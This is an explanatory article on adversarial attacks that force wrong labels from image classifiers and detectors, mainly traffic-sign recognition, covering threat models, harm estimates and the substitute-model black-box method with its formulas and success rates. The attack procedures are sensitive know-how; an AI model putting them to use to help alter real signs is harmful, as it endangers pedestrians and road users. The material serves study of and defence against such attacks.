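# Forced misclassification in machine perception: traffic signs, digits and objects

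## What is an attack on the output integrity of a perception model?

A perception model is a computer program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "stop sign", "7" or "rifle". Most current ones are neural networks, which a training procedure fits to a large number of labelled examples. An attack on the output integrity of such a model makes it return the wrong label. The attacker usually leaves the model alone and changes the image, or the object in front of the camera, in a way that a person would not notice or would dismiss as unimportant. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for the field, traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In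 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two images of a stop sign that look identical to people. One is an ordinary photograph. The other is the same photograph with a calculated pattern of small pixel changes, which a neural network classifies as a yield sign. The researchers had trained the network themselves on German road signs, and they altered an image file rather than a physical sign. They write that an attacker could perhaps use such an image to make "a car without failsafes" behave dangerously, but would first have to alter the physical sign, for example with stickers or paint, so that the change appeared in the car's camera picture.

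### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a row of numbers. For example, a greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high becomes 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by its own stored weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each label, so ten scores for the digits 0 to 9. Designers usually scale the scores to add up to one, like probabilities. The model outputs the label with the highest score.

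A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, however small the margin. A sign that scores 0.41 for "stop" and 0.40 for "yield" gets the same label as one that scores 0.99 for "stop", though it takes far less to change its label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, that a classifier returns a class even for input unlike anything in its training data. For example, a road-sign classifier given a picture of a cat will output some road sign.

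A detector must find the objects in a scene before it can label them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how one detector, YOLO v2, does this. The program divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five rectangular boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position and size, a confidence that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The program multiplies the confidence by the highest of those probabilities and drops the box if the product is below a threshold, set at 0.1 in the paper. Finally, it removes boxes that largely repeat one another. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out promising regions and then label each one.

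Unlike a classifier, a detector can report nothing at all. To hide a stop sign from a detector, an attacker has to push the confidence score of every box that might contain the sign below the threshold, and keep doing so as the sign grows and shifts in the picture from an approaching car. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued from this that attacking a detector is very different from attacking a classifier. Automated cars may well contain both. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024) describe using a detector to locate cars, pedestrians and other critical objects, and a classifier to determine finer details such as the colour of a traffic light or the meaning of a sign.

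### The definition

Papernot and colleagues call the model under attack an oracle, a term from cryptography for something that answers queries and reveals nothing of how it works. For an image x, the oracle O computes a score O_j(x) for each of N classes, which they number from 0 to N−1. The attacker sees only the winner:

Õ(x) = argmax_j O_j(x)

"Argmax" means the index j at which the score is highest. The attacker then looks for an altered image

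x* = x + δ, where δ is the smallest change z for which Õ(x + z) ≠ Õ(x)

The image x* is the nearest one to x that gets a different label. The paper describes this as an attack on the oracle's output integrity.

Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write the usual condition as ‖x* − x‖_p ≤ ε, where the distance between the two images must stay within a limit ε and p sets how that distance is measured. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel, and with p = 0 it is the number of pixels that change. A faint tint over a whole stop sign is therefore small with p = ∞ but large with p = 0, while the reverse is true of a small black sticker. Attackers rarely find the true minimum, because a neural network provides no formula for it, so they search for a change that works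 and is small enough.

The formula also omits the true label, because it compares only the model's label for x* with its label for x. If a model misread a clean stop sign and the perturbation corrected the error, the formula would count that as a successful attack. The definition therefore also has to require that the model was right about x and that people still read x* as they read x. Researchers can measure how people read x*. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) showed people several patterns meant to make a car report a stop sign that is not there. Of the participants, 68% identified a competing design that contained the word STOP as a stop sign, while 21% took the paper's own design for a normal sign. A model that reports a stop sign where most people also see one has hardly made an error. Researchers disagree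 about whether the change must also be invisible, and *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) notes that larger changes that people ignore can also confuse a model.

### Integrity beside confidentiality and availability

Security engineers have long grouped the ways a system can fail under confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *SoK*, Papernot and colleagues apply this scheme to machine learning. An attack on confidentiality extracts something secret, such as a sign reader's weights or the pictures in its training set. An attack on availability keeps people from using the system or makes it too slow or erratic to rely on. Integrity concerns whether the output is right. These categories can overlap. If a forged sign makes a car stop dead on a motorway, the wrong label is a failure of integrity, but the car also brings the traffic behind it to a standstill,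 which Papernot and colleagues would count as a denial of service.

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by when they happen. "Poisoning" tampers with the training data or the model during training, while "evasion" alters the inputs of a finished model. The doctored stop sign is a case of evasion. It succeeds only at component level, meaning that the model's output was wrong. A system-level success would require a car to drive through the junction because of that output, and the formula does not cover what the car does.

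### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the label the attacker chose. If a model knows 43 kinds of sign, an attacker who wants a stop sign misread can succeed with any of 42 labels, but one who wants it read as "speed limit 80" can succeed with only one. Success rates for the two are therefore not comparable, and a reader needs to know which one a paper reports. The 2016 attack that produced the "yield" label was untargeted, and "yield" was apparently just the wrong label the network happened to output.

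For detectors, it is more natural to classify attacks by what happens to the object. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, so that a car's display stays blank even though there is a stop sign at the junction. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, as when a poster on a fence registers as a stop sign and the car brakes on an open road. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) uses both names, and its appearing attacks are targeted because the attacker chooses which object appears. An altering attack makes a real sign register as a different one, such as a stop sign as a yield sign. Terms vary between papers. Eykholt and colleagues use "disappearance" and "creation" for hiding and appearing, and the abbreviation "AA" can mean either an appearing or an altering attack.

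### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Someone who downloads a published road-sign classifier, for example, can calculate exactly how each pixel affects each score. Vassilev and colleagues consider full knowledge a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The assumption can be realistic, though, because companies install models on phones and other devices that a skilled owner can take apart.

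A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most send in images and see the outputs. Some services return scores, which show whether a change is helping even before the label changes. An oracle, as defined above, returns only the label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as the network's layout but not its weights.

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the car function that reads road signs by camera and shows them to the driver or acts on them. It is a black box to nearly everyone. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that commercial TSR systems are closed-source and that no effective general method exists for reverse-engineering them. The owner of such a car can query the system roughly by driving past a printed sign and watching the dashboard,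 but has to drive past a sign for every query.

Black-box attacks are feasible because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. An attacker can design a sticker using a freely available detector whose weights are all open to inspection, then put it on a real stop sign and hope that the unknown model in a passing car errs as well. Papernot and colleagues trained a stand-in model on the target model's answers and relied on transfer from the stand-in to the target.

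### Why small changes add up

Surprisingly, a change too slight to notice can change the label a model gives an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this mostly to arithmetic. A simple example is a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight and adds up the products, then answers "3" if the total is above zero and "7" if it is below. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.02 and an image of a 3 scores 1.2, well above zero.

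Now move every pixel by 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. Where the weight is positive, lower the pixel, and where it is negative, raise it. Each move takes 0.1 times the size of that weight off the score, and none of the moves cancel:

784 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.568

The score drops by about 1.57, from 1.2 to −0.37, and the answer becomes "7". (The sum assumes that every pixel has room to move. One that is already fully black cannot get blacker, and a real attack loses something there.)

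The attack depends on the direction in which each pixel is shifted. If someone shifts the same pixels by the same 0.1 but chooses each direction at random, the effects mostly cancel. With every weight of size 0.02, the typical change in the model's score is 0.1 × 0.02 × √784, or 0.056. That is 28 times smaller than when the directions are chosen to add up, and far too small to change the model's answer. This is why a model can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a cleaner-looking one that someone has deliberately altered.

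In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, for a step ε, a mean absolute weight m and n pixel values. The shift therefore grows with n, while the step that a viewer might notice stays the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with the same weights a step of 0.02 would overturn the lead of 1.2. A step of that size is about five of the 255 brightness increments in an ordinary image file.

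Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of those altered with a step of 0.25. Nearly all the pixels in these images are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily after a change of this size.

A deep network is not linear, but the authors claim it is close enough over short distances because designers favour nearly linear building blocks, which are easy to train. The gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes, then takes the place of the weights. A deeper network misread 89.4% of the digits altered in this way, again at a step of 0.25. This is decent evidence for the claim, since a method that treats the network as linear should fail if the network bends sharply within the step. It does not explain why training produces weights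 that human vision does not share. Vassilev and colleagues mention one possible answer, which is that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. The two accounts are compatible. The method needs the gradient, which a white-box attacker can compute but an attacker with only oracle access cannot.

### MNIST and GTSRB

Research on these attacks often uses two image datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training a model and 10,000 for testing it, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign, 39,209 for training and 12,630 for testing. The photographs vary in size, and Papernot and colleagues resized them all to 32 by 32 pixels.

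These datasets are attractive largely for practical reasons. The images are small, so experiments need little compute. They come with correct labels, and research groups can compare results on a shared test set. GTSRB is also useful because a wrong label has an obvious meaning on the road.

Neither is a deployed system. A model trained on GTSRB receives a picture already cropped to a single sign, whereas a car must first find the sign, using a moving camera in varying light. Such a model may also fail to recognize another country's signs. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) trained a classifier from scratch on the German images, and it could not recognize American stop signs, although both countries use a red octagon marked STOP. The researchers had to add 150 pictures of American signs to the training set before they could attack the classifier.

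## Which wrong labels do harm, and to whom?

Researchers usually score a sign classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so mistaking a pedestrian-crossing sign for a school-crossing sign lowers the score as much as reading a "30" speed limit as "80". The first error still leaves a driver watching for people on the road, but the second could send a car past a school at more than twice the limit.

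Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, measured both accuracy and dangerous errors on the same models. They trained three classifiers on the German road-sign photographs and attacked each with projected gradient descent, a white-box method that changed the pixels in ten small steps, each meant to raise the model's error. Under attack, VGG16 still labelled 56.77% of the signs correctly, and EfficientNetB0 labelled 55.47% correctly. But VGG16 made 195 errors of the kind that the researchers had ranked as most dangerous, 65% more than EfficientNetB0's 118, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant choosing the one that made more of these errors.

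### A cost table for road signs

Gao and colleagues rate every possible confusion between two signs on a three-level scale. Level 0 poses no safety risk, level 1 has minor effects and is unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 may lead to a serious accident. The table applies their scale to five errors. Levels marked "est." are estimates based on their definitions, and Gao and colleagues assigned the others.

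| Real sign | Label | What a car that obeys the label does | Who is in danger | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yield | Slows, and may enter the junction without stopping | Crossing traffic, people on foot, the car's occupants | 1–2 (est.) |
| Stop | Speed limit 60 | Drives straight through the junction | Crossing traffic, people on foot, the car's occupants | 2 |
| Speed limit 30 | Speed limit 80 | Speeds up, or no longer warns a driver who is speeding | Mostly people on foot and cyclists | 2 |
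| No sign | Stop | Brakes on an open road | The car's occupants and those in the car behind | 1–2, depending on the road (est.) |
| Pedestrian crossing | School crossing | Nothing different | Nobody | 0 |

Gao and colleagues calculate a risk score by giving each level 2 error ten points, each level 1 error one point and each level 0 error none, then dividing the total by the number of images. Under attack, VGG16 scores 0.55 and EfficientNetB0 scores 0.42. The ten-point weight is arbitrary, but the ranking does not depend on it, because VGG16 made more errors at both level 1 (1,522 against 1,497) and level 2.

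The levels are judgements, and some are hard to defend. Gao and colleagues give level 0 to a stop sign read as a danger warning or as "go right", although a car that obeyed either label would not stop. In a second collection of signs, they give level 1 to a very similar error, a stop sign read as "front or right". They also rate a speed limit of 120 read as 60 no better than a limit of 60 read as 120, though only the second error makes a car go faster.

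*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) is much stricter. It argues that most confusions between legal categories lead directly to a breach of the traffic rules, and it treats them all as critical. The disagreement is mainly about what to count, since a car that overlooks a no-parking sign breaks the law but injures nobody.

Harm can also be measured in money. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) builds a cost matrix from estimates for sign violations, including potential fines and vehicle damage, and describes the values as specific to the user. In that matrix, reading a speed-limit sign as a stop sign costs more than reading it as a construction sign. But the car's owner pays the fines and repair bills, while a pedestrian probably has the most to lose when a car misreads a 30 sign, so a matrix built only from the owner's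 bills would understate the harm of that error.

### How bad the crash would be

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so driving at 80 km/h instead of 30 multiplies the energy by (80/30)², or about 7. The braking distance grows by the same factor. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead, the driver takes one second to react, and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops after about 13 metres. At 80 km/h, it travels 22 metres before the driver brakes, so it hits the child at full speed.

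Injury also depends on what the car hits. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the official compilation of crashes that US police reported that year, allows a rough comparison:

- Of 69,041 crashes that began with a car hitting a pedestrian, 6,777 were fatal, or about one in ten.
- Of 1.39 million angle crashes, the typical collision at a junction, 7,044 were fatal, or about one in 200.
- Of 1.75 million rear-end crashes, 2,701 were fatal, or about one in 650.

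The pedestrian figure is probably too high, because few people call the police when a car brushes someone without injuring them. Even so, the gap is wide enough to distinguish the errors in the table by severity. Detecting a stop sign that isn't there mostly risks a rear-end crash, which usually damages only the vehicles. Missing a real stop sign risks an angle crash, and reading a 30 speed limit sign as an 80 puts pedestrians at risk.

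Official crash figures show what is at stake with stop signs. NHTSA counts 867,069 vehicles in 2023 crashes where a stop sign controlled the traffic, about 8% of all vehicles in reported crashes. Of these, 265,458 were in crashes that injured someone and 3,148 were in crashes that killed someone. The figures count vehicles, not crashes or deaths, so a two-car collision can appear twice.

Recent death counts don't separate stop signs from other places without traffic lights. The Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety* reports 12,036 deaths in 2022 in crashes at or near intersections and driveways, of which 4,204 involved a junction with traffic lights. The remaining 7,832 cover stop signs, yield signs, driveways and junctions with no control. *The National Intersection Safety Problem* gives an older but narrower count of 3,340 deaths in 2007 at junctions with stop, yield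 or other regulatory signs, or 38% of intersection deaths that year.

Human drivers cause crashes like these without an attacker, so the totals indicate how dangerous a stop-controlled junction is, not how often anyone tampers with the sign. The totals also combine crashes where the driver stopped first with crashes where the driver failed to stop. In an older study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which excluded four-way stops, about two-thirds of crashes at stop signs involved drivers who said they had stopped first. A relatively small share involved drivers who failed to stop, but those crashes caused more serious injuries. A car that misread the sign and drove on would add to this second group.

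### What cars do with a sign label

A wrong label does no harm until a person or a machine acts on it. Cars respond to sign labels in roughly four ways: they show the sign on the dashboard, warn a driver who is breaking the limit, hold the speed down, or brake. The driver decides everything when the car only shows the sign, and less with each response after that.

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is common. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found that 13 documented a windscreen camera for TSR. They found no such evidence for Chevrolet and Subaru. By their sales figures, the 13 brands sold about 10.7 million of the 15 brands' 13.0 million vehicles. The number with TSR may be lower, because a brand may offer it only on some models.

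In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires makers of cars, vans, lorries and buses to fit a related function, intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which helps the driver keep to the speed limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed rules. They have applied since July 2022 and work through type approval, the process by which an authority clears a vehicle design for sale. ISA must determine the current limit, show it to the driver, and either warn a driver who exceeds it or control the speed.

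A car may get the speed limit from road signs, signals from roadside infrastructure, an electronic map, or some combination of these. The preamble adds that a real sign with a number on it "should always take precedence" over any other information in the car. The approval test applies this rule by having examiners choose at least three speed-limit signs whose positions are missing from the car's map. The car must show each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign (a separate distance limit applies at very low speeds). The rule makes sense for roadworks, where the map is out of date and the temporary sign is right. It also helps an attacker, because a car built this way will use an altered number on a sign even when its map has the correct limit.

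If the maker chooses warnings, the car flashes a light, then sounds an alert or makes the accelerator pedal vibrate or push back. At a steady speed, the alert comes after six seconds if the driver is slightly over the limit and after three seconds at 30% over. (A maker may also use the pedal alone, with different timings.) If the maker chooses speed control, the car cuts engine power within 1.5 seconds. Cars and vans may also apply the brakes, but must not decelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared. The driver can override the control by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch ISA off until the next time the car starts.

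These limits make some forced labels much less dangerous than others. If a car with speed control reads an 80 sign as 30, it slows to 30 over at least 4.6 seconds and about 70 metres. That may surprise the driver behind, but it is much gentler than an emergency stop. If the same car reads a 30 sign as 80, it shows the wrong number and no longer responds to speeds between 30 and 80. ISA does not press the accelerator, so a driver who knows the street can stay at 30. A cruise control that took its set speed from the label could speed up by itself, and Wang and colleagues name Tesla's as an example of a system that tries to react to signs by itself. ISA has no bearing on a misread stop sign because it deals only with speed limits.

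Type approval for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) does not test for attacks. The test signs must have no significant damage, including vandalism. On a test drive of up to 400 kilometres, the car must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance. The preamble mentions "manipulated" signs, but it describes ISA as a "best-effort" aid and says the driver always remains responsible for obeying the traffic rules.

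### Expected harm as a product

The expected harm of an attack, averaged over all the cars that pass the altered sign, is a product of four terms:

expected harm = chance that the attack forces the label × chance that the system acts on it × chance that no person or second system corrects it × size of the harm

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. If an attack can produce several labels, the total is the sum of the products for each label. Laboratory papers mostly measure the first term. Measuring the second and third requires tests on real cars with real drivers.

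Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Someone alters a 30 sign outside a school. Half of the passing cars act on sign labels, and in one case in ten neither the driver nor anything else corrects the mistake. A car that uncorrectedly follows a limit of 80 counts as 100 points of harm. A targeted attack makes 20% of the cars read "80", so the expected harm per car is

0.20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.0 point

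An untargeted attack is easier, and it forces some wrong label on 60% of the cars. One in ten of those labels is a much higher speed limit, which again counts as 100 points. The rest, such as "no overtaking" or "slippery road", average 2 points.

0.06 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.30
0.54 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.054

The total is about 0.35 points, so the untargeted attack does about a third as much harm as the targeted one, though it succeeds three times as often. The targeted attack would still do more harm if it worked on only 8% of cars. The figure of one in ten is at least plausible. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where the attack aimed for any error, the most dangerous level made up 16% of one model's errors and 7% and 4% of the other two models' errors.

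If the same person alters a stop sign instead, and driving through the junction counts as 100 points, nearly any wrong label will do, because the car only has to fail to recognise the stop sign. The untargeted attack now causes 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 3.0 points per car, while a targeted attack that makes 20% of cars read "speed limit 80" causes 1.0. Requiring a particular label only makes the attack fail more often. The calculation slightly overstates the harm from the untargeted attack, as some cars will read "yield" and slow down. A hiding attack has the same effect without producing any label.

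Choosing a specific wrong label makes an attack more harmful when only a few wrong labels are dangerous, as with a speed limit sign. When the danger comes from losing the right label, as with a stop sign, any error is enough to cause harm. Appearing attacks, which make a system detect a sign that isn't there, belong to the first group because a phantom "no parking" sign would do little harm.

The four terms are also linked. An 80 on a school street is absurd, and a driver or a map check will probably catch it. A 50 is less dangerous but easier to believe. Suppose people miss the false 80 one time in ten and the false 50 four times in ten, and measure harm by the car's energy relative to its energy at 30. The false 80 then scores 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71 and the false 50 scores 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.1, so the false 50 does more expected harm. Different invented numbers could easily reverse this result, but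 a table that scores labels only by severity can't show that the milder error may do more harm.

The third term is also why the same attack can do much more harm in a driverless car. If one driver in ten fails to correct an error, removing the driver without adding another safeguard multiplies the expected harm by ten. A map, a second camera or an automatic brake that detects the crossing car can offset some of that increase.

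### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers already rate hazards in a similar way. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, is the international standard for the functional safety of a car's electronics. Part 3 includes a procedure for hazard analysis and risk assessment. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out on a dark, winding road. Engineers rate such an event on three factors. Severity is how bad the injuries could be, from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure is how often the driving situation comes up. Controllability is whether someone can still avert the injury. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes controllability as the ability of a driver or passenger to override the automation.

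Together, the three ratings set a safety level from A to D, which determines how demanding the engineering requirements are. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* gives steering as an example of D, the strictest level.

If a car reads a 30 speed limit sign as 80, severity is in the top class because a pedestrian may die, and exposure is high because cars pass such signs every day. Controllability depends on what the car does with the label. A driver who sees the wrong number on the dashboard can ignore it, but a passenger in a driverless car may have no pedal to press, so the driverless car needs much more protection against the same error.

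Severity corresponds to the last term of the product and controllability to part of the third. Exposure fits less well, because an attacker can choose when and where to act. For an ordinary fault such as headlight failure, it makes sense to ask how often a car drives on a dark, winding road, because the timing of the failure doesn't depend on the road. But someone who wants to do harm will pick the junction with a hedge on the corner at the hour when children leave school, so an average over all driving will understate the risk. However, an altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, while a software fault can affect every car of a given model.

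### Five kinds of harm

Road signs mostly threaten injury, but other perception models put different things at risk, and it is useful to separate five kinds of harm.

The main concern with cars is injury, and the people injured are often outside the vehicle. They never agreed to rely on its camera and cannot override it.

Wrong labels can cause financial loss, such as a dented bumper when a car brakes for no reason, or a wrong payment when a bank's machine misreads the amount on a cheque. To profit from a cheque, an attacker has to control which digit the machine reads, because misreading a 1 as a 7 increases the payment while the reverse reduces it. The bank or its customer bears the loss, depending on who notices the error and when.

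A wrong label can cast suspicion on someone who has done nothing. If a camera misreads a number plate, a stranger may be fined, and a false weapon alarm may bring armed police to a person holding something harmless. The choice of label matters a great deal if the attacker wants to frame a particular person. An attacker who only wants to escape a fine can use any wrong plate number, and whoever owns that number becomes an accidental victim.

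Disruption covers blocked roads, evacuated buildings and staff time lost to checking false alarms. Each incident may be minor, but one phantom sign on a busy road can hold up hundreds of people. The harm can also outlast the attack. Drivers and guards who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, which raises the third term of the product for everyone.

A missed threat occurs when a model fails to report something dangerous, such as a real rifle at a school entrance. As with the stop sign, any wrong label is enough to cause this harm. The model's owner can reduce missed threats by lowering the score at which the model raises an alarm, but the model will then flag more umbrellas and musical instruments. That moves some of the risk from the people the system is meant to protect to people wrongly accused of carrying weapons.

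## How can someone who sees only the labels force wrong ones?

An attacker who can only query an oracle cannot compute the gradient that the fastest attacks need. Papernot and colleagues got around this by training their own stand-in model, which they call a substitute. Because they knew all its weights, they could use a white-box method to make adversarial examples on it and then send them to the oracle.

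### Training the substitute

No attacker can query every possible image. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has 256^784 versions. Papernot and colleagues tried sending random noise instead, but the substitutes failed to learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. The method that worked starts from a few realistic images and adds new ones where the oracle's labels are likely to be informative:

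1. The attacker collects a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit, and picks a network design that suits images.
2. The attacker asks the oracle for the label of every image in the set.
3. The attacker trains the substitute on the images and the oracle's labels.
4. For each image, the attacker computes a slightly altered copy, shifted in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, and adds it to the set.
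5. The attacker goes back to step 2 with the larger set.

The rule for step 4 is

S_{ρ+1} = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ

Here S_ρ is the set of images after ρ rounds, x is an image in that set, and F is the substitute. J_F(x) is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each label and a column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that label's score changes as that pixel's value increases. Õ(x) is the oracle's label for x, and the square brackets select the row for that label. sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, λ is the step size (0.1 in most of the experiments), and ∪ joins the new images to the old ones.

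Suppose the oracle labels an image "7". The attacker makes a new image by raising each pixel value by 0.1 where an increase would raise the substitute's score for "7", and lowering it by 0.1 where an increase would lower the score. The attacker then queries the oracle with the new image. If the label is still "7", the substitute correctly identified what makes a 7. If the label is "1", the next round of training corrects the substitute. The substitute only has to switch from one label to another in roughly the same places as the oracle, even if it doesn't read digits well.

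Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six rounds. That growth soon becomes a problem if the service charges for queries or limits them. Papernot and colleagues therefore tested a version that, after three normal rounds, makes copies of only 400 randomly chosen images per round. Ten rounds then take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds raised a substitute's agreement with a locally trained digit network from 78% to 89% of test images.

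### Transferring the examples

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker makes adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇_x c(F, x, y))

The cost c(F, x, y) grows as the substitute's output for image x moves away from the correct label y, and ∇_x c is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack again uses only the signs of the gradient, and it moves every pixel by ε, the strength of the attack. This is the same arithmetic that turned a 3 into a 7 in the linear example. It requires no further queries, so an attacker who has built the substitute can alter as many images as they like.

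Papernot and colleagues tested the method on digit readers from three online services and on a traffic-sign classifier they trained on their own machine. The table shows the share of images altered at strength 0.3 that each oracle misclassified. The number of labelled images is calculated from the doubling.

| Oracle | Starting images | Images labelled by the oracle | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 150 from the MNIST test set | 9,600 | 84.24% |
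| MetaMind, digits | 100 that the researchers drew on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Local model, GTSRB signs | 500 or 1,000 from the GTSRB test set | 32,000 or 64,000 | 64.24–69.03% |
| Amazon, digits | 100 from the MNIST test set | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google, digits | 100 from the MNIST test set | 800 | 88.94% |

MetaMind's service spent 36 hours training a model on 50,000 MNIST images that the researchers had uploaded, and it reported an accuracy of 94.97%. The researchers never saw the design or weights of this model, the oracle. They started one substitute model from digits they had drawn by hand. It was only 67% accurate, yet more than three-quarters of the examples made on it fooled the oracle, which shows that an attacker doesn't need images from the oracle's own dataset. In the road-sign experiment, the least accurate of the three substitutes, at 60.12%, also produced examples that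 transferred about as well as those from the other two, or better.

The substitute's design matters more than its accuracy, though Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of design as limited. They compared nine designs against a local digit model at a strength of 0.4. When the substitute copied the oracle's design, 76% of the examples fooled the oracle, compared with 43% when the substitute had no convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. An attacker who knows that the task involves images would choose convolutional layers anyway.

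Amazon's rate was high because its service used logistic regression, according to the company's documentation. Logistic regression is a linear model, so the effects of small changes to many pixels add up directly. All the rates include some errors the models would have made without an attack. MetaMind's model misread about 5% of ordinary digits, and Amazon's and Google's misread about 8%.

The experiments differed from an attack on a working system in several ways. The researchers set up the three online models under their own accounts, so no customer depended on them. The images were tiny, and they altered image files rather than physical objects. A strength of 0.3 changes a pixel by nearly a third of the range from black to white. Handwritten digits stay readable after such a change, but recent attacks on photographs often limit the change to 16 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.06.

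### Any wrong label or a chosen one

All the rates in the table count any wrong label as a success. Papernot and colleagues also recorded which wrong labels the MetaMind model gave. At a strength of 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8. As the strength increased, it labelled most digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the original digit. An attacker could therefore predict the wrong label fairly well but not choose it. For example, an attacker who wanted a 3 read as a 9 at a strength of 0.25 would have failed at least 89% of the time.

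An attacker with full knowledge of the model can choose which wrong class it assigns. In *SoK*, Papernot and colleagues describe a white-box attack that put MNIST digits into a chosen class with 97% success. They conclude that a black-box attacker finds it harder to choose the class, but they don't explain why.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared attacks that aim for any wrong label with attacks that aim for a chosen one. They used five published networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image collection, and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They chose a target label with an unrelated meaning for each photograph, made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the other four. When the attack aimed for any wrong label, the other networks misread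 61% to 95% of the examples. When it aimed for the target label, they gave that label for 0% to 4% of the examples, although the network used to make the examples gave it every time.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and changed it by varying amounts in two directions, one of which was the gradient of one network. They mapped the label each network gave at every point on the resulting plane. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline in all five networks, so a change that pushes the image out of that region in one network will probably do so in the others. Outside the region, the networks' labels matched much less often. Just beyond the edge, three closely related networks all switched to "orange", but further out their labels differed too. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so most possible targets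 did not appear on it. This is a flat slice around a single photograph and proves little by itself, but it fits the transfer rates well, because an untargeted attack only has to leave a region that the models share, while a targeted attack has to reach another region that may lie elsewhere in each model.

Attackers can improve their chances by designing each altered image to fool several models at once. Liu and colleagues made images using four networks as substitutes and tested them on a fifth, which gave the target label for 11% to 46% of them. This took larger changes, averaging about 30 brightness levels per pixel compared with 23 for the single-network attack. When any wrong label counted as success, images made with four substitutes fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with changes of about 17 levels.

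The researchers also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service, without knowing its training data or its list of labels. Of the targeted examples made using several networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real content, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For examples made using one network, only 2% received labels close to the target. The researchers judged closeness themselves, because Clarifai's labels didn't match theirs. The test still avoids one weakness of the 2016 experiments on rented models, because Clarifai had built this service for its own customers.

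The two groups disagree about why examples transfer. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradient signs of their digit substitutes matched the oracle's far more often than they would by chance, mainly at the central pixels, where the ink is. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost unrelated, although untargeted examples still transferred well. Both findings can be right, since a substitute that learns from the oracle's labels may well come to share its gradients, while networks that different people trained separately may share only the outline of the region that gets the correct label.

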